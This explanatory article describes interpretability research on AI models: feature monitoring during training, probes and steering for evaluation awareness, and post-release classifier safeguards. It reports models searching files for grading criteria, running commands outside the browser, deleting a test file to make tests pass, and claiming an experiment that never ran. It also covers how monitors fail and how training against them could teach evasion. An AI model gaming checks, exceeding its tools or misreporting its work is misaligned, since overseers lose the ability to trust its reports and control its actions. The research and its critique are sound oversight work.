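Features related to breaking rules had less predictable effects. They made the transgression more likely in some contexts. In others they made it less likely, apparently by drawing attention to the risk. A developer who suppressed such a feature to prevent bad behaviour could therefore remove what would have made the model stop. This is a reason to test the direction of an edit's effect in many contexts, even when the feature's label seems to make it obvious.

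### Monitoring without edits

Anthropic also reads hidden states without changing them. While training Mythos Preview, it monitored autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task).

1. The researchers periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
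2. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1 percent relative to a calibration set.
3. A Claude-based system grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the feature had responded only to text about the concept or to fiction.
4. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

This process found an episode in which the model searched the computer's files for the grading criteria of its task. In another, the model lacked the tools for a task in a web browser and opened an application finder to run commands outside the browser.

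Reviewers can read a flagged transcript and judge the behaviour themselves, but a threshold at the top 1 percent produces many false alarms. Scoring a transcript by its highest activation also makes long transcripts more likely to trigger a false alarm. Suppose a feature crosses its threshold by chance at one token in 100,000. This would flag about 1 percent of transcripts with 1,000 tokens, but 63 percent of those with 100,000 tokens. A developer who calibrates a monitor on short conversations can't assume that its false alarm rate will hold for an agent that works for hours.

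Anthropic says that it never used the feature activations as a direct training signal. Rewarding a model for low activations could teach it to misbehave without triggering the monitor.

A feature can help detect an error without being a useful target for editing. In one test of Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model said that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which made the researchers suspect an intent to deceive. Tracing the computation showed that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and that this earlier result had overridden the tool's output. The deception features became active only after the model had misreported the output, so suppressing them would not have addressed the cause of the error.

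Probing and steering also gave different results in Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. The researchers built a probe from the mean difference in hidden states between prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that left this out. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with a tool that describes hidden states in words, but a steering vector from a similar contrast changed the model's behaviour in audits. The comparison is indirect because the two vectors came from different prompts.

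The researchers used the describing tool to find signs of evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6 percent of the model's turns in audits. They found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 percent, in 465 transcripts from the company's own coding sessions. So the model apparently distinguished many audits from ordinary work. But coding sessions also involve fewer high-stakes decisions, and Anthropic notes that the model might wrongly suspect a test more often in serious situations in real use.

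### Readings that nobody can check

The white-box section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, relies on written descriptions of hidden states and reports no steering. An AI investigator used these descriptions to examine transcripts and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had said. The hidden states came from an early version of the model.

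In one coding session, the model proposed two strategies for a browser game and wrote that the second had won decisively "in my runs". The descriptions of its hidden states referred to an invented experiment. The model had no tool for running code, so it could not have run the experiment, which supports that part of the reading. The transcript isn't enough to confirm the further claim that the model knew it was inventing the experiment when it wrote the sentence, or that this knowledge influenced what it wrote.

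The investigator worked on transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The method can therefore add detail to known cases, but it can't show how often a model hides something when its behaviour looks normal.

Different methods of reading a model's hidden states can also give conflicting results. In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. It broke another test and deleted that test's file. The descriptions of its hidden states mentioned a grader at about 10 percent of tokens, although the model never wrote about one. The autoencoder showed no features for grader awareness. Anthropic is inclined to believe the descriptions and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether the apparent awareness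 affected the model's actions, and they had no reference answer to settle the disagreement.

### Safeguards after release

The steering experiments above took place in tests, so they don't show what a permanent edit would do in a public product. The card for Mythos 5.1 describes a different safeguard for released models, which uses classifiers to detect prohibited uses. When a classifier flags one, the system either ends the conversation or passes it to a less capable model. Neither action changes the original model's hidden states.

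Anthropic also tested this arrangement for side effects by repeating its behavioural audit with the safeguards switched on, in about 720 investigations per model. Handing a conversation to another model made several scores slightly worse, because the replacement was less well aligned. A permanent edit would need at least this kind of test, run on the whole system as the public would use it, in addition to any validation-probe score.

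Independent replication would also help. Anthropic chose the vectors, strengths and tests for its own models, and in the check for unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6, both the oracle and the grader were Claude models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about a later card, arguing that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. It also argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. Outside researchers could use other vectors and graders, but only if a developer gave them access to the hidden states.

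Even a successful repeat would not show how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic writes that even a perfect understanding of a model in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about its real-world behaviour. It calls for observing the model in fully realistic, high-stakes situations, where no edit is needed to make the test convincing.
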